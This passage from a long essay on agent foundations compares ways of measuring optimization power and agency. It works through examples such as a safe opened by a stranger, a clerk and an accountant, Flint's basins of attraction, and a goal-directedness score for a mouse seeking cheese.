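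He applies the idea to the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows the grid at one moment can work out all its later states, so it is a toy version of Laplace's world. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer in it, using about 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess against itself. Someone who recognises the chess game can then predict what the grid will do by working out White's best move, without following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. This is riskier than following every cell, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine.

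This raises a difficulty, because anyone who has the starting grid and the rule already has an exact description of everything that follows. Describing the grid in terms of chess can't make that description more complete. It only saves calculation, which a fully informed predictor has no need to save. Dennett accepts that predictions from the physical stance are better than all others, though they usually require too much computation to be practical. But his test requires a description to beat only the full list of dots, not every rival description. Describing the pattern as a chess player passes that test, even if someone has a better description.

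Yudkowsky's second condition is stricter, because he allows talk of optimization only where no better description makes it unnecessary. By his standard, a better physical description makes it redundant to describe the grid as a chess player, at least for anyone who can use the physical description. By Dennett's standard, both patterns are there. Yudkowsky is answering a question about what an observer should say, and Dennett one about what the data contain, so they are not disagreeing about the grid. Dennett's question is closer to whether the system has stopped being an optimizer.

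Dennett's realism can leave the choice between patterns to the observer. Two people may bet on the next dot, one using a simple pattern that is often wrong and the other a complicated one that is seldom wrong, and both may get rich. He thinks the same can happen when two people interpret somebody's beliefs and desires. They may disagree about what she will do on an important occasion, yet each do well in the long run, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right. Optimization power depends on a preference ordering, so if two orderings fit a system equally well, observers who agree about everything it does may still give it different scores.

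### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) accept that the answer is relative to an observer, and calculate it. They call a system a device if one describes it directly by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if one describes it by what it is trying to maximise. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win, since the alternative is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

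The observer starts with a range of possible devices and a range of possible agents, and gives each range a prior probability of one half. Let *M*(device) be the average probability that the devices give to the system's observed actions, and *M*(agent) the same for the agents. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(agent | actions) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

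| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, judged by an observer who allows changes of goal | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
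| The same path, judged by an observer who doesn't | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

For the straight path, the gap of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The verdict depends heavily on the observer. In the two rows about changing balloons, the path is the same but the verdict reverses, with overwhelming odds each way. Both observers know the same amount about the path, but they differ in which agents they consider possible. The random path shows a weakness of the method, which has only two categories and assigns random movement to one of them with a probability of 92%.

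Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer with no limit on computation, who admits every computable device and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. One of those devices is an interpreter, a program that takes any goal, works out the best action and performs it. Any agent can therefore count as a device at the extra cost of the interpreter. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, then

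*M*(device) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × *M*(agent)

and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1. That may be a large number, but it doesn't grow however long the observer watches. For such an observer, calling something an agent saves at most the fixed cost of explaining what an agent is.

The result changes if the observer also counts computing time, because the interpreter has to do a lot of planning and so is heavily penalised as a device. Orseau and colleagues warn that this can go too far. If the observer ignores planning time when calling the system an agent but counts it when calling the system a device, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. The verdict thus depends on what the observer can compute, as Demski would expect, and also on how the observer chooses to count computing time.

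### Frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim, that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from a definition on which an agent has four properties, and argue that each depends on such a commitment:

- **A boundary.** Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
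- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model identifies an agent depends on which variables one puts in it.
- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C could have the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour at all. One needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction, to say which goals are meaningful.
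- **Adaptation.** A rule that gives the same response whenever it gets the same input may count as adaptive because its outputs vary, or as fixed because the rule never does.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a formal proof nor a rigorous definition of a frame. Their examples show that someone has to make these choices. The examples give less support to the claim that the choices are arbitrary, since the way a thermostat is built gives a reason to draw its boundary in one place rather than another. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame.

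*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on a frame, it would be a property of a perspective instead of a system, and so could not be objective. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Agency is objective in the same way if people who adopt the same frame must reach the same verdict about whether a system is an agent.

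Dependence on a frame is also different from dependence on knowledge. The fully informed predictor can include Bohr's stick or leave it out, and either way it faces the same question as anyone else who draws the boundary there. Its knowledge affects the answer only if the frame refers to what the observer knows, for example by counting a goal as meaningful only when it helps the observer predict. A predictor who needs no help would then find no goal meaningful. A rule about how the system would respond to disturbances doesn't depend on the observer's knowledge, so the predictor could still find the driver's goal.

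## Which facts should the measure treat as unknown?

Three people each open a safe with a million possible six-digit codes on the first attempt. A stranger dials at random and is lucky, a clerk dials the code that the manager gave him that morning, and an accountant works the code out from a note. If an open safe ranks above a shut one, all three score log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, against random dialling. The clerk scores 0 against the manager's probabilities, because the manager was sure the clerk would open the safe.

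The score can be finite and above zero only if the measure treats some facts as unknown. Writers on optimization have made several proposals about which facts these should be.

### Whether an optimizer is present

Suppose a guard finds the safe open and doesn't know whether anybody competent was at the dial, though he may know everything else about the safe and the building. He can ask how likely the safe would be to be open if nobody competent had been there. This is Yudkowsky's baseline "in the absence of optimization", from *Measuring Optimization Power*. He can use the score as evidence that an optimizer was there.

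But as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected, the guard also needs the probability that the safe would be open if there was an optimizer. Somebody who has the code always gets in, so the open safe favours that explanation over random dialling by a million to one, which is 19.9 bits of evidence, the same as the score. If the guard initially gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that the person at the dial had the code, he should now be 99% sure. But if the rival explanation is that someone narrowed the codes down to a thousand and guessed, the odds are only a thousand to one, or 10 bits of evidence, while the score is still 19.9.

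The same reader conceded that the score would work as evidence if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose the range is 0 to 100 bits and there are enough different outcomes to fill it. A 10-bit result then favours an optimizer by about 15 to 1, and each further bit doubles the odds, but a result below about 6 bits is evidence against one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead scores a system by how well a utility function predicts its behaviour, without relying on how improbable the outcome is.

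The guard can use this baseline because he doesn't know who was there. Once he has watched the camera footage, he has to pretend he doesn't know. Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), finds this pretence artificial. To imagine a car that turns at random and usually misses the airport, the passenger has to forget the driver's skill but nothing else. Demski suspects that a written procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget, so he regards the measure as a check to apply to agents one has already found.

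Altair replied that only some cases require forgetting. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses already held the earlier belief, so they have nothing to forget. Someone admiring a friend's competence has to remove the friend from their picture of the situation and imagine a typical person instead, but Altair thought people do this easily and get meaningful results. Demski agreed, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version.

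*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), which Demski wrote with three colleagues, raises a related problem. An optimizer is supposed to hit a small target, meaning an improbable one, but the target isn't improbable to someone who knows the optimizer is aiming at it. A reader suggested using the target's probability without the agent. The reply was that this works when the observer considers the agent only one possibility, because the observer's beliefs then already cover the case without it. But it doesn't define an optimizing system, because a system would stop being one as soon as the observer was sure it was one. The fully informed predictor is always sure, and if it imagines a particular world without the accountant, it gives her either 0 bits or infinitely many, as it did with the driver.

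### Keeping the observer's honest beliefs

Demski's own proposal uses the observer's actual beliefs, so she doesn't have to forget anything. Suppose Alice doesn't know the code to the safe, but Bob does, and Alice believes he knows what he is doing. If she wanted the safe open and learned which code Bob would dial, she would dial the same one. On Demski's definition, she therefore sees Bob as optimizing for an open safe.

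The definition gives a yes or a no instead of a number of bits. Demski suggests getting degrees by comparing advisers. If Alice would still follow Carol after hearing from Bob, but would drop Bob after hearing from Carol, she trusts Carol more. But a reader found that these comparisons can form a cycle, so they can't serve as a scale of strength. In the reader's example, Alice has to guess a hidden coin toss. Yves is wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe once in a hundred, while Xavier's answer reveals only whether Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Zoe over Yves, and Yves over Xavier. But with only Zoe and Xavier to listen to, she would abandon Zoe whenever Xavier's answer showed that Zoe was wrong.

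Another reader pointed out that a good chess player wouldn't copy a weak player's moves, and so wouldn't see the weak player as an agent. Altair had a similar worry about children, who seem to him to be agents even though he does everything better than they do. Demski answered that children surprise him often enough to count as agents. For the remaining cases, he would judge from a smaller perspective, with less time, memory or data. He also suggests that Alice should judge from the beliefs she held before she learned the particulars of the case.

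Demski's definition still requires us to choose which facts to treat as unknown. The fully informed predictor already has the code, so it learns nothing from Bob. To see Bob as Alice does, it must set aside some of its knowledge, and the definition doesn't determine how much.

### What would have happened by default

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add that their default distribution could also be what one believes before acting. For the safe, the possible defaults give quite different scores:

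- If nobody touches the dial, the safe is almost certain to stay shut, so opening it scores a huge number of bits.
- If the default is to dial at random, the score is 19.9 bits.
- If the default is to call a locksmith who succeeds 95% of the time, the score is 0.07 bits.
- If the baseline is the belief of a supervisor who was 90% sure that the accountant would get in, it is 0.15 bits.

The supervisor has taken the optimizer into account, so the 1.44-bit limit applies if the supervisor is calibrated. The other three baselines leave the accountant out. They help with decisions because they show how much room for improvement an alternative would have left. For example, a bank with a good locksmith on call gains little from employing someone who can solve notes. The remaining unknown is how the default would have turned out. The fully informed predictor knows that too, so its answer is again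 zero or infinity.

The date of the belief also matters, because the difference between two states' scores measures a change in the world only if both scores use the same baseline. Altair allows the baseline to change as events unfold, but his rules for comparing two states assume that it stays the same. Suppose the safe stands open from nine to ten, and at half past nine the guard learns that the clerk had been sent to open it and had the code. The open safe scores 19.9 bits at nine and almost nothing at ten, a difference of nearly −20 bits, although the door hasn't moved.

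### Which plan the optimizer picks

Yudkowsky's method of rating a plan against all the plans one might have picked assumes, by contrast, a well-informed observer. This observer knows the probable consequences of every plan from "a superior epistemic vantage point", or has measured them by repeated trials, and treats only the choice of plan as unknown.

The fully informed predictor can work out what would happen after each of the million codes. It finds that only one opens the safe, which gives 19.9 bits. For the airport driver, it finds that 27 of the 59,049 routes reach the airport, which gives 11.1 bits. It also knows which code and route the optimizer will choose, but this doesn't affect the result, because the baseline weights the plans without predicting the choice. Somebody still has to supply the list of plans and their weights.

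An observer who knows less than the predictor can use this method to separate a good plan from a lucky one. Suppose the observer knows that the code begins with 417 but doesn't know the last three digits. Each of the thousand codes beginning with 417 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and every other code has none. Dialling any of the thousand therefore scores log₂(1,000,000/1,000), or about 10 bits, even though 999 of them leave the safe shut. For the predictor, each plan in a deterministic world has only one possible result, so a plan's expected value is its actual value, and the stranger's lucky code is as good as the accountant's.

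The method also applies to things nobody wants for their own sake. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which can count as highly optimized because of what it does for its owner. Altair's broader version compares the actual course of events with every possible one. The optimizer stays in the comparison, but the many courses of events that don't move up the ordering outweigh its effect on the average. This version needs a weight for every course of events. Altair accepts this requirement because he thinks optimization is meaningful only relative to some expectation.

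A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a similar measure, based on how likely it seemed beforehand that one would get at least the plan's expected utility. If prior beliefs about utility follow a bell curve and the plan's expected utility is one standard deviation above the mean, that probability is about 0.16, which gives about 2.7 bits. But the baseline here is a set of beliefs about results rather than a list of plans, and the predictor's beliefs have no spread, so the measure fails for the predictor.

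### What the optimizer itself knew

Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes from the actions he can think of, most of which start with logging in, and not from strength or status.

One way to remove this advantage is to treat the optimizer's own information as known and everything else as unknown. Anyone with the password could have logged in, so the fool and the clerk with the code both score 0 bits.

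The accountant's note contains two clues. The first three digits of the code are the manager's office number, 417, which is on the door. The last three form the only three-digit number that equals the sum of the factorials of its digits. (The factorial of 5, written 5!, is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) She finds that 1! + 4! + 5! = 1 + 24 + 120 = 145, and dials 417145. Someone who knew only the office number would have had a thousand codes left to choose from. Compared with a random guess among that thousand, she scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The other 10 or so of her 19.9 bits came from the office number.

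| Who opens the safe | Score against random dialling | Score against what the person knew | Average of the second score over many such safes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger, by luck | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| The clerk, who has the code | 19.9 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The accountant, who solves the note | 19.9 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |

A single opening separates information from everything else, but it doesn't separate skill from luck, and the stranger actually comes out on top. The average does separate them, because the stranger opens only one safe in a million. (The last column assumes that the accountant always solves the note.)

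"What the optimizer knew" needs care, because the note fixes the code completely. An observer who saw every consequence of the note would have one candidate left instead of a thousand, so the accountant would score 0. By that standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem from known axioms has achieved nothing. The baseline must therefore include the accountant's facts but leave out some of what follows from them, and deciding how much to leave out is the same problem as setting a budget for computation. The baseline also can't be her own credence that she will succeed, because that credence is close to 1 if she is sure she can solve such notes.

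The score also depends on when we list her knowledge. A spy who spends a month obtaining the code and then dials it scores 0 bits, like the clerk, if we list what the spy knew just before dialing. If we list what the spy knew at the start of the month, the score is 19.9 bits. The second score seems fairer, since most of the work was obtaining the code.

The fully informed predictor can calculate these scores as well as we can. It can read the note and the number on the door, count the thousand candidates and get 10 bits. The accountant's knowledge is a fact about her, so it doesn't change when somebody else learns more. The method is harder to apply to natural selection, because it isn't clear what would count as its knowledge.

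Yudkowsky instead adjusts for such advantages by division. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposes measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the optimization that earlier went into the system. Subtraction works better for the clerk, because his 19.9 bits of success minus the 19.9 bits of information in the code leave 0, while division gives 1. A reader objected that simply dividing by "resources" makes little sense, and suggested asking how a system's output changes as each input varies. Treating the optimizer's information as known does something like this for one input. Wealth needs similar treatment, since a rich man can open the safe by hiring a locksmith. We could compare him with someone equally rich who spends the money at random.

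### A presumed level of competence

We might gauge how impressive the accountant is by asking what fraction of people would have solved the note. If one reader in ten would, she scores 3.3 bits. This comparison gives everyone the same note and treats the reader's identity as unknown.

People often use such a baseline without noticing, which is why, as Yudkowsky observes, they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them. They measure only the part that would have taken *them* some effort. In 2008 he thought this was one reason many people saw no progress in AI. Programs didn't yet match even the solutions humans found obvious, so people overlooked the programs' real gains over random search. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he quotes Lenat and Feigenbaum, whose definition of intelligence explicitly refers to observers. They define it as the power to find an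 adequate solution quickly in "what appears a priori (to observers) to be an immense search space".

A reader called Toby tested the measure with two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first task, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the second task seems much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

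Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because Toby sees at once that a short program can do it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the second. He concluded that one should build "impressiveness" out of optimization power instead of starting with impressiveness, because it depends on how humans in particular break up a problem.

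His contrast between Deep Blue and its programmers shows one of the complications. Suppose a program solves notes like the accountant's and opens a thousand safes. If we count each safe separately, the program earns 10 bits per safe, or 10,000 bits in all. But someone who can see how to write the program will find the thousand openings no more impressive than writing it once, because the total measures what happened to the safes rather than what the programmer had to think of.

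The score the predictor computes depends on whose competence we presume. If it uses its own competence as the standard, every solution is obvious and every score is zero. If the standard is a stated group of people, one in ten of whom would solve the note, the predictor can count them and get 3.3 bits, the same score anyone else would get.

### The ground before anyone has seen it

Some optimizing systems, such as the probes that roll into craters on a foggy planet, have no knowledge, competence or plans. For the probes, Altair adopts the viewpoint of someone above the fog who knows that the planet is roughly spherical and expects a probe to stay about where it lands.

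Suppose a crater is a kilometre in radius and a probe stops within 10 metres of the lowest point, at the centre. If the observer above the fog thought the probe equally likely to stop anywhere in the crater, the chance of this result was 1 in 10,000, so it counts as 13.3 bits of optimization. Once the fog clears, the observer would expect the probe to stop there, so the same result counts as almost 0 bits.

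Altair says that the crater is interesting relative to the other landscapes on which the probe might have landed. The bits therefore come from the ground. Varying the ground gives a high score, while varying the probe gives a score near zero, because almost any probe would have rolled to the bottom, whatever was inside it. Varying the rocket that later carries samples back to Earth gives a high score, because its parts must be in a very particular arrangement for it to leave the ground at all.

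Altair's alternative baselines for the rocket can divide the credit further. Suppose Earth takes up a trillionth of the region of space around the two planets, and one in a million of the orbits that start from the launch site with the fuel's energy reaches Earth. Reaching Earth then scores 39.9 bits against all positions and 19.9 bits against those orbits. The energy and launch site account for the 20-bit difference, because the first baseline treats them as unknown and the second treats them as known. The remaining 19.9 bits measure how well the rocket selects an orbit that reaches Earth.

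The predictor can see the ground through the fog, so the measure gives a score of zero when it uses the predictor's own beliefs about the ground. But if somebody lists the landscapes or orbits to compare, the predictor can calculate where the probe or rocket would end up in each.

### An impossibility result

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later tried to find the right measure by listing the properties it should have. They worked with utilities instead of a mere ranking, and looked for a score that depends on a default distribution *p*, the distribution *p*ₐ that an action brings about, and a utility function *u*. They wanted it to meet six conditions:

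1. Small changes in *p*, *p*ₐ or *u* never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility the same as under the default.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. If an action's results are a probabilistic mixture of two distributions, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

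They proved that a measure meets all six exactly when it is the action's expected utility, on a scale that puts the default's expected utility at zero. One such measure is

(Eₐ[*u*] − E*ₚ*[*u*]) / (*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂))

where Eₐ and E*ₚ* are the averages under *p*ₐ and *p*, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two fixed outcomes that set the unit, with *x*₁ the better. This was a disappointment, because they had hoped for something that would add to expected utility in the way that Shannon's information adds to probability. They treat the result as moderately strong evidence that no such measure exists, since a subtler choice of unit might still turn out to be interesting.

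Optimization power itself fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

This doesn't obviously count against optimization power. One reader gave the example of someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but the reader asked why it should require more optimization than the robbery. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought this a reasonable point, though they could also see a case for crediting only useful achievements. Altair thinks optimization has nothing to do with utility functions, in which case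 the conditions describe something other than optimization.

They also report a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, that drops the sixth condition. For an action that improves on the default, it measures how far the default distribution must shift to reach an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Raising the chance of opening the safe from one in a million to 99% scores 6.6 bits, and raising it from one half to 99% scores 2.3 bits.

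The theorem doesn't determine which facts to treat as unknown. It holds for any distribution *p*, whether *p* describes the guard's beliefs, the accountant's information or random dialling. Garrabrant's measure also requires somebody to supply *p*.

But the theorem is relevant to the predictor's zeros and infinities. Suppose the predictor knows that the safe would otherwise have stayed shut, and we take the difference in utility between open and shut as the unit. The formula above then gives a score of exactly 1 to the accountant, the clerk and the lucky stranger, and it would give the same score to someone who found the door unlocked and pulled it. A measure of the gain in utility therefore still works when the default is fully known, but it no longer shows how hard the target was to hit.

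### One baseline or several?

For the accountant's single success, the proposals give quite different numbers.

| Question | What is left open | Score | The fully informed predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the open safe a sign that somebody competent was there? | Whether an optimizer was present | 19.9 bits | 0 or infinity |
| How much could she improve on the locksmith? | Whether the locksmith would succeed | 0.07 bits | 0 or infinity |
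| How good was the code she chose? | Which code she would choose | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |
| How much did she add to the office number? | The last three digits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| How unusual is her ability? | Who reads the note | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

The best argument for a single baseline is that strength should be a property of the optimizer. If people can choose the baseline freely, their choice can change how optimizers rank. The stranger ties with the accountant when the baseline is random dialling, beats her by 10 bits when it is what each of them knew, and falls far behind her on average. Someone who wants to compare an engineer with natural selection needs a scale that stays the same whatever question is being asked.

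Of the proposals here, Yudkowsky's ranking of plans is the best candidate for that scale. Nobody has to forget the optimizer to use it, and the predictor gets the same answer as everyone else. It can also reproduce some of the other scores. The accountant's 10 bits come from the same ranking, with the list of plans limited to codes that begin with 417. Her 3.3 bits come from weighting each code by how many readers of the note would dial it. These scores could therefore be treated as one measure applied to different lists of plans, but then the choice of baseline becomes a choice of list, and we still have to decide which list is right for the accountant.

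The case for several baselines is that their scores don't contradict one another. A climber can be both 3,000 metres above the sea and 200 metres above the valley floor. Altair takes this view when he asks what expectation the result is supposed to be surprising against. Demski also wants to study agents from the perspective of various probability distributions. On this view, someone who has all five scores, and knows which facts each one treats as unknown, has nothing more to learn about how strongly the accountant optimized.

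The second view is more convincing, because no single number could serve both the guard, who wants to know whether someone had the code, and an employer, who wants to know whether the accountant could solve another note. But this view doesn't make every answer acceptable. An employer would be wrong to hire the clerk for scoring 19.9 bits, because that score treats the code as unknown, and the clerk had it in his pocket.

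## Can optimization be defined without anyone's ignorance?

The guard and the employer each had to treat some fact as unknown. Other definitions of optimization seem to avoid this. Most of them describe what a system would do in other circumstances, and one measures how hard it is to describe a single state. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* notes that a formal definition might settle whether a system is optimizing without giving anyone a practical way to find out. The fully informed predictor could still apply such a definition.

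### Converging despite disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The range of starting states is its basin of attraction. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint's definition depends on how robustly the system reaches its final state, whereas Yudkowsky considers how improbable that state is.

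One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* = 1 and repeatedly moves the guess a small step down the slope of (*x*² − 2)², which is lowest when *x*² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it. Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can store, but a predictor that followed the program from each of those numbers would find a smaller one. With the step size in the essay, each update is

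*x* → *x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2)

which leads to the following results:

| Starting guess | Where the program ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | √2 |
| 15 | √2 |
| 0 | 0, because the slope there is zero |
| −1 | −√2 |
| 20 | −√2, because the first step overshoots to about −11.8 |
| 30 | Nowhere, because the guesses swing between ever larger positive and negative numbers |

Every guess from just above 0 to about 15.8 leads to √2. The predictor can work this out even though it knows that the program started at 1, just as it could determine what the wheel's controller would do after other jolts.

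Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. To turn a list of successful starting points into a number of bits, someone has to weight the starting guesses. Suppose the baseline is to leave the starting guess alone, and the guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 15. Only 1 in 750 of them is within 0.01 of √2, so getting that close scores 9.6 bits. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 2, 1 in 100 is that close, and the same program scores 6.6 bits.

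Someone also has to choose the disturbances. Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it, so Flint calls this system more robust than the ball alone. But flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill, and the ball alone has no such weakness. Which system is more robust depends on how much barriers count compared with flipped bits. It also depends on how long the systems are observed. Flint accepts that every closed system eventually runs out of power and decays, and suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to a stated time.

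Daniel C, a writer on LessWrong who works with the researcher Aram Ebtekar, points out a deeper difficulty: reversible physical laws never send two exact starting states to the same final state. When the ball stops, the molecules in the ground are moving slightly differently depending on where it started. In classical mechanics, a set of exact states also keeps the same total volume as it evolves. A predictor that tracks every molecule therefore sees no narrowing. The narrowing appears only in a description that includes the ball's position and leaves out the heat in the ground.

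Flint uses a similar count of states to argue that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, since nearly all its possible states are already in the disordered set it moves towards. By that count, the ball and its surroundings are weak too, because far more states have the ball at rest and the ground slightly warmer than have the ball still up the slope. To call the ball an optimizing system, we have to choose which variables to describe. The predictor can leave the heat out of a description while knowing all about it, so this choice doesn't require ignorance.

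Flint's definition applies to the whole system and doesn't identify which part is the optimizer. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, given that the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing generally has no answer. A reader suggested that an object performs a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimizing system for that task. This test does identify individual objects, but the airport driver's fuel again qualifies along with the driver.

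### Holding one part fixed

A researcher in agent foundations has proposed a way to give credit to a part without removing it. It uses a causal network, which is a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect. We choose an earlier variable *p*, a later variable *f* and a section *A* of the network. We then change *p* very slightly and see how much *f* changes, once with *A* free to respond and once with *A* frozen at the values it actually took. In bits, the measure is

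Op(*A*; *p*, *f*) = −log₂(change in *f* with *A* responding / change in *f* with *A* frozen)

Strictly, the two changes are derivatives. Suppose a room had started 0.1 °C warmer. If the heater had run exactly as it did, the room would also have finished 0.1 °C warmer. If the thermostat could respond, the room would have finished only 0.025 °C warmer. The second change is 1/4 of the first, so the thermostat scores 2 bits.

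This calculation uses no probabilities and considers only histories very close to the actual one. It also separates the thermostat from some of the things it depends on. If the fuel tank is nearly full, freezing the fuel level changes nothing, so the fuel level gets no credit. But freezing the flow of fuel to the burner also stops the heater from responding, so the flow gets as much credit as the thermostat.

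A measure that compares only nearby histories can miss a large effect. Suppose a thermostat set to 25 °C moves the room one degree towards that temperature at each of ten steps. A room that starts at 10 °C finishes at 20 °C, and one that starts at 10.1 °C finishes at 20.1 °C. The difference between them is unchanged, so the thermostat scores 0 bits even though it has warmed the room by ten degrees. If the room starts at 20 °C, a small difference in starting temperature disappears completely and the score is infinite.

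The researcher simulated a thermostat with a smoother response near 25 °C and added up the share of variation it removed across all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 °C. The total was 19.96 degrees. This is about what one would expect, because the starting temperatures span 40 degrees and the final temperatures, from 15 to 35 °C, span only 20. Halving the size of each step halved the total. But the total also depends on the range someone chooses. For starting temperatures between 5 and 14 °C, it would be zero, because no room that starts there gets close enough to 25 °C in ten steps.

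Like Touchette and Lloyd's bound, this measure has no preference ordering, so a device that kept the room at a steady 5 °C would score just as well.

### A mouse that usually goes towards the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and three colleagues, does include a goal. Following Dennett, it defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how well we can predict a system by assuming that the system pursues that goal. In its main example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right.

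We choose the variable that represents the decision (here, the mouse's move) and a utility function (here, whether it gets the cheese). For each average utility the mouse could achieve, we find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. We then take the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare it with a prediction that gives every move the same probability.

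If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8. The score is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ ≈ 0.28 bits

The paper uses natural logarithms and gives this as 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 in the paper's units.

The fully informed predictor knows where the cheese is each time. The last column of the table shows what happens if it uses that knowledge when the cheese is on the left.

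| What the mouse does | Score if the cheese is equally often on each side | Score if the cheese is certainly on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Moves at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the cheese certainly on the left, the measure can't tell a mouse that follows the cheese from one that always goes left. To tell them apart, the predictor has to let the position of the cheese vary. It doesn't have to forget anything about the mouse, though. Even if it knew the cause of every mistake, the 80% mouse would still score 0.28 bits, as long as those causes varied as before. (The mouse that avoids the cheese gets full marks because the measure detects any strong connection with the goal. MacDermott and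 colleagues say that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.)

Like optimization power, this measure tends to fall as the target gets larger. In a simulation on a grid with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 in natural-log units when the goal was one square, 16.8 when it was three and 18.9 when it was four. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be aiming for a small target.

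The result depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the goal can be any function of the mouse's own moves, every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score, including one that always goes left. If the mouse is pursuing something the observer didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on how the observer divides up the moves. If we count walking right and running right as different moves but don't divide moves to the left, the mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 1.08 bits instead of 1. Calculating the score also requires trying out other behaviours in the mouse's surroundings, so a record of what the mouse did is not enough.

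### If its actions had different effects

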